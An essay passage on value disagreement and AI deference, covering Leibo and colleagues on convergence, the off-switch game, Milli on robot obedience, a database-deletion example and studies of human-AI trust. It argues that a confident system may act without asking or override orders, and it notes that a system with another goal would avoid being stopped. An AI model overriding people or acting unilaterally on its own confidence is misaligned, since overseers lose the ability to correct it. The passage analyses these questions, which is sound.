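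Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, reject the assumption that informed people will converge. They compare this assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without contradiction. They argue that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. For example, people disagree about whether a fair share is an equal one or depends on need, effort or rank, and societies have built very different institutions on each answer. In their view, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold people together, and AI systems should learn the norms of the communities they work in.

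One reader answered that coherent extrapolated volition doesn't require everyone to want the same things. It would have an AI system act where people's values already cohere and would not impose coherence elsewhere. This is a good reply, but one of the essay's authors responded that somebody still has to judge where values cohere, and can do so only from inside a particular culture. To people in another culture, the result could look like an imposition.

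The persistence of real disputes does not refute the prediction that views would converge under ideal conditions, because no society has ever argued under such conditions. For the same reason, the prediction gives little guidance to anyone designing a system now.

Leibo and colleagues go too far when they extend their scepticism to facts. People with different theories can still examine the same evidence, as astronomers with very different models of the heavens could all look at Venus. Leibo and colleagues hold that standards of evidence depend on culture as much as any other norm does, and they decline to assume that views will converge on any question. But they also separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those caused by incompatible values, and it is hard to see how they could do so without the distinction between fact and opinion that they mostly reject.

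The essay has the stronger case on values, since people can agree on every fact and still want opposite outcomes, as the two duellists would even if they agreed on the odds. As Leibo and colleagues say, research is needed to find out whether more knowledge would bring people's deepest values closer together. If it did, the reason might be that people share a biology and upbringing, which AI systems lack.

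### Deferring to a system that knows more

An AI system may be far better informed than its user about the matter in dispute, but whether the user should let it decide also depends on its goals.

In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley modelled a robot that wants whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to the person. Acting has an expected value of E[U], and switching off has a value of 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth

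E[max(U, 0)]

This is never less than either alternative, because the person stops the robot only when the action would do harm.

Suppose that deleting a database is worth 10 to the person if they no longer want it, and −30 if they do. The expected values depend on how sure the system is that they no longer want it, and on how often the person makes the wrong decision:

| System's probability that deletion is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is never wrong | Wait for a person who is wrong 20% of the time |
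|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |

When an AI system is unsure, it does best to wait for the person's answer, even if the person is fallible. When it is nearly certain and the person often makes mistakes, it does better by acting without asking. If its confidence is justified, the person also does better when it acts without asking, and should let it do so.

Smitha Milli and colleagues examined the second situation in "Should Robots be Obedient?" (2017). They showed that when people sometimes give orders that do not serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows every order literally. The robot can learn what somebody usually wants from a long series of orders, even if some of them are mistakes. The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about,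 because the robot may then treat a sensible order as a mistake and confidently override it. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide when to obey but lean towards obedience.

Both papers give the robot the person's goal, so its only errors are errors of belief. With a different goal, the same knowledge can do harm. Suppose that a system has to delete one of two databases. Deleting the abandoned one is worth 10 to the person, and deleting the live one is worth −90. A system that cannot tell them apart picks at random, for an average of −40. Now let it learn everything about both:

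- If it shares the person's goal, it deletes the abandoned database, and the person gets 10.
- If its goal is to free as much disk space as possible, and the live database is larger, it deletes that one, and the person gets −90.

The same information leaves the person 50 better off in the first case and 50 worse off in the second. If the person could leave both databases alone, they should let the informed system choose only if the probability that it shares their goal is above 0.9. Proof that the system is an expert on databases does not raise that probability. The second system would also have no reason to wait for the person's decision, because the person would stop it from achieving its goal.

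Better knowledge does not always make a conflict worse. For example, the person and AI B would both keep a database if they knew for certain that it was in use. Knowledge does harm when it helps the system find options that are good by its own standard but bad by the person's.

### After the system makes a mistake

People who can't inspect a system's goals or knowledge often judge it by its mistakes. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion", but it is not a general dislike of machines. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

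Oktar and colleagues reconcile the two findings by proposing that people accept an algorithm's advice until it makes an unexpected and atypical mistake, and then infer that it represents the problem differently than they do. One error is weak evidence that a system is less accurate than a person, so abandoning the system is often unwise. But an error that no person would make is better evidence that the system represents the problem strangely. Other errors may then turn up where nobody is looking for them, so some of the lost confidence is reasonable.

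How much less a user should trust an AI system after a disagreement depends on what caused it. If the system lacked a fact, the user can supply it and carry on. If the system sorts the subject into different categories than the user does, its advice is suspect wherever that difference matters. If it was pursuing a different goal, even its correct answers need checking, because it may give correct answers only when they suit that goal.

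More recent evidence suggests that people are also poor at deciding when to take good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were the better judges, but adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was better.

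A trial with 50 doctors, which Goh and colleagues published the same year, shows how this can happen. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Far better models have since replaced it, so there are probably more cases now in which a person would do well to defer. But the diagnoses had known answers, and everyone in the trial wanted to find them. When a system's goal is in doubt, a user may have good reason to overrule it, even if doing so reduces accuracy.
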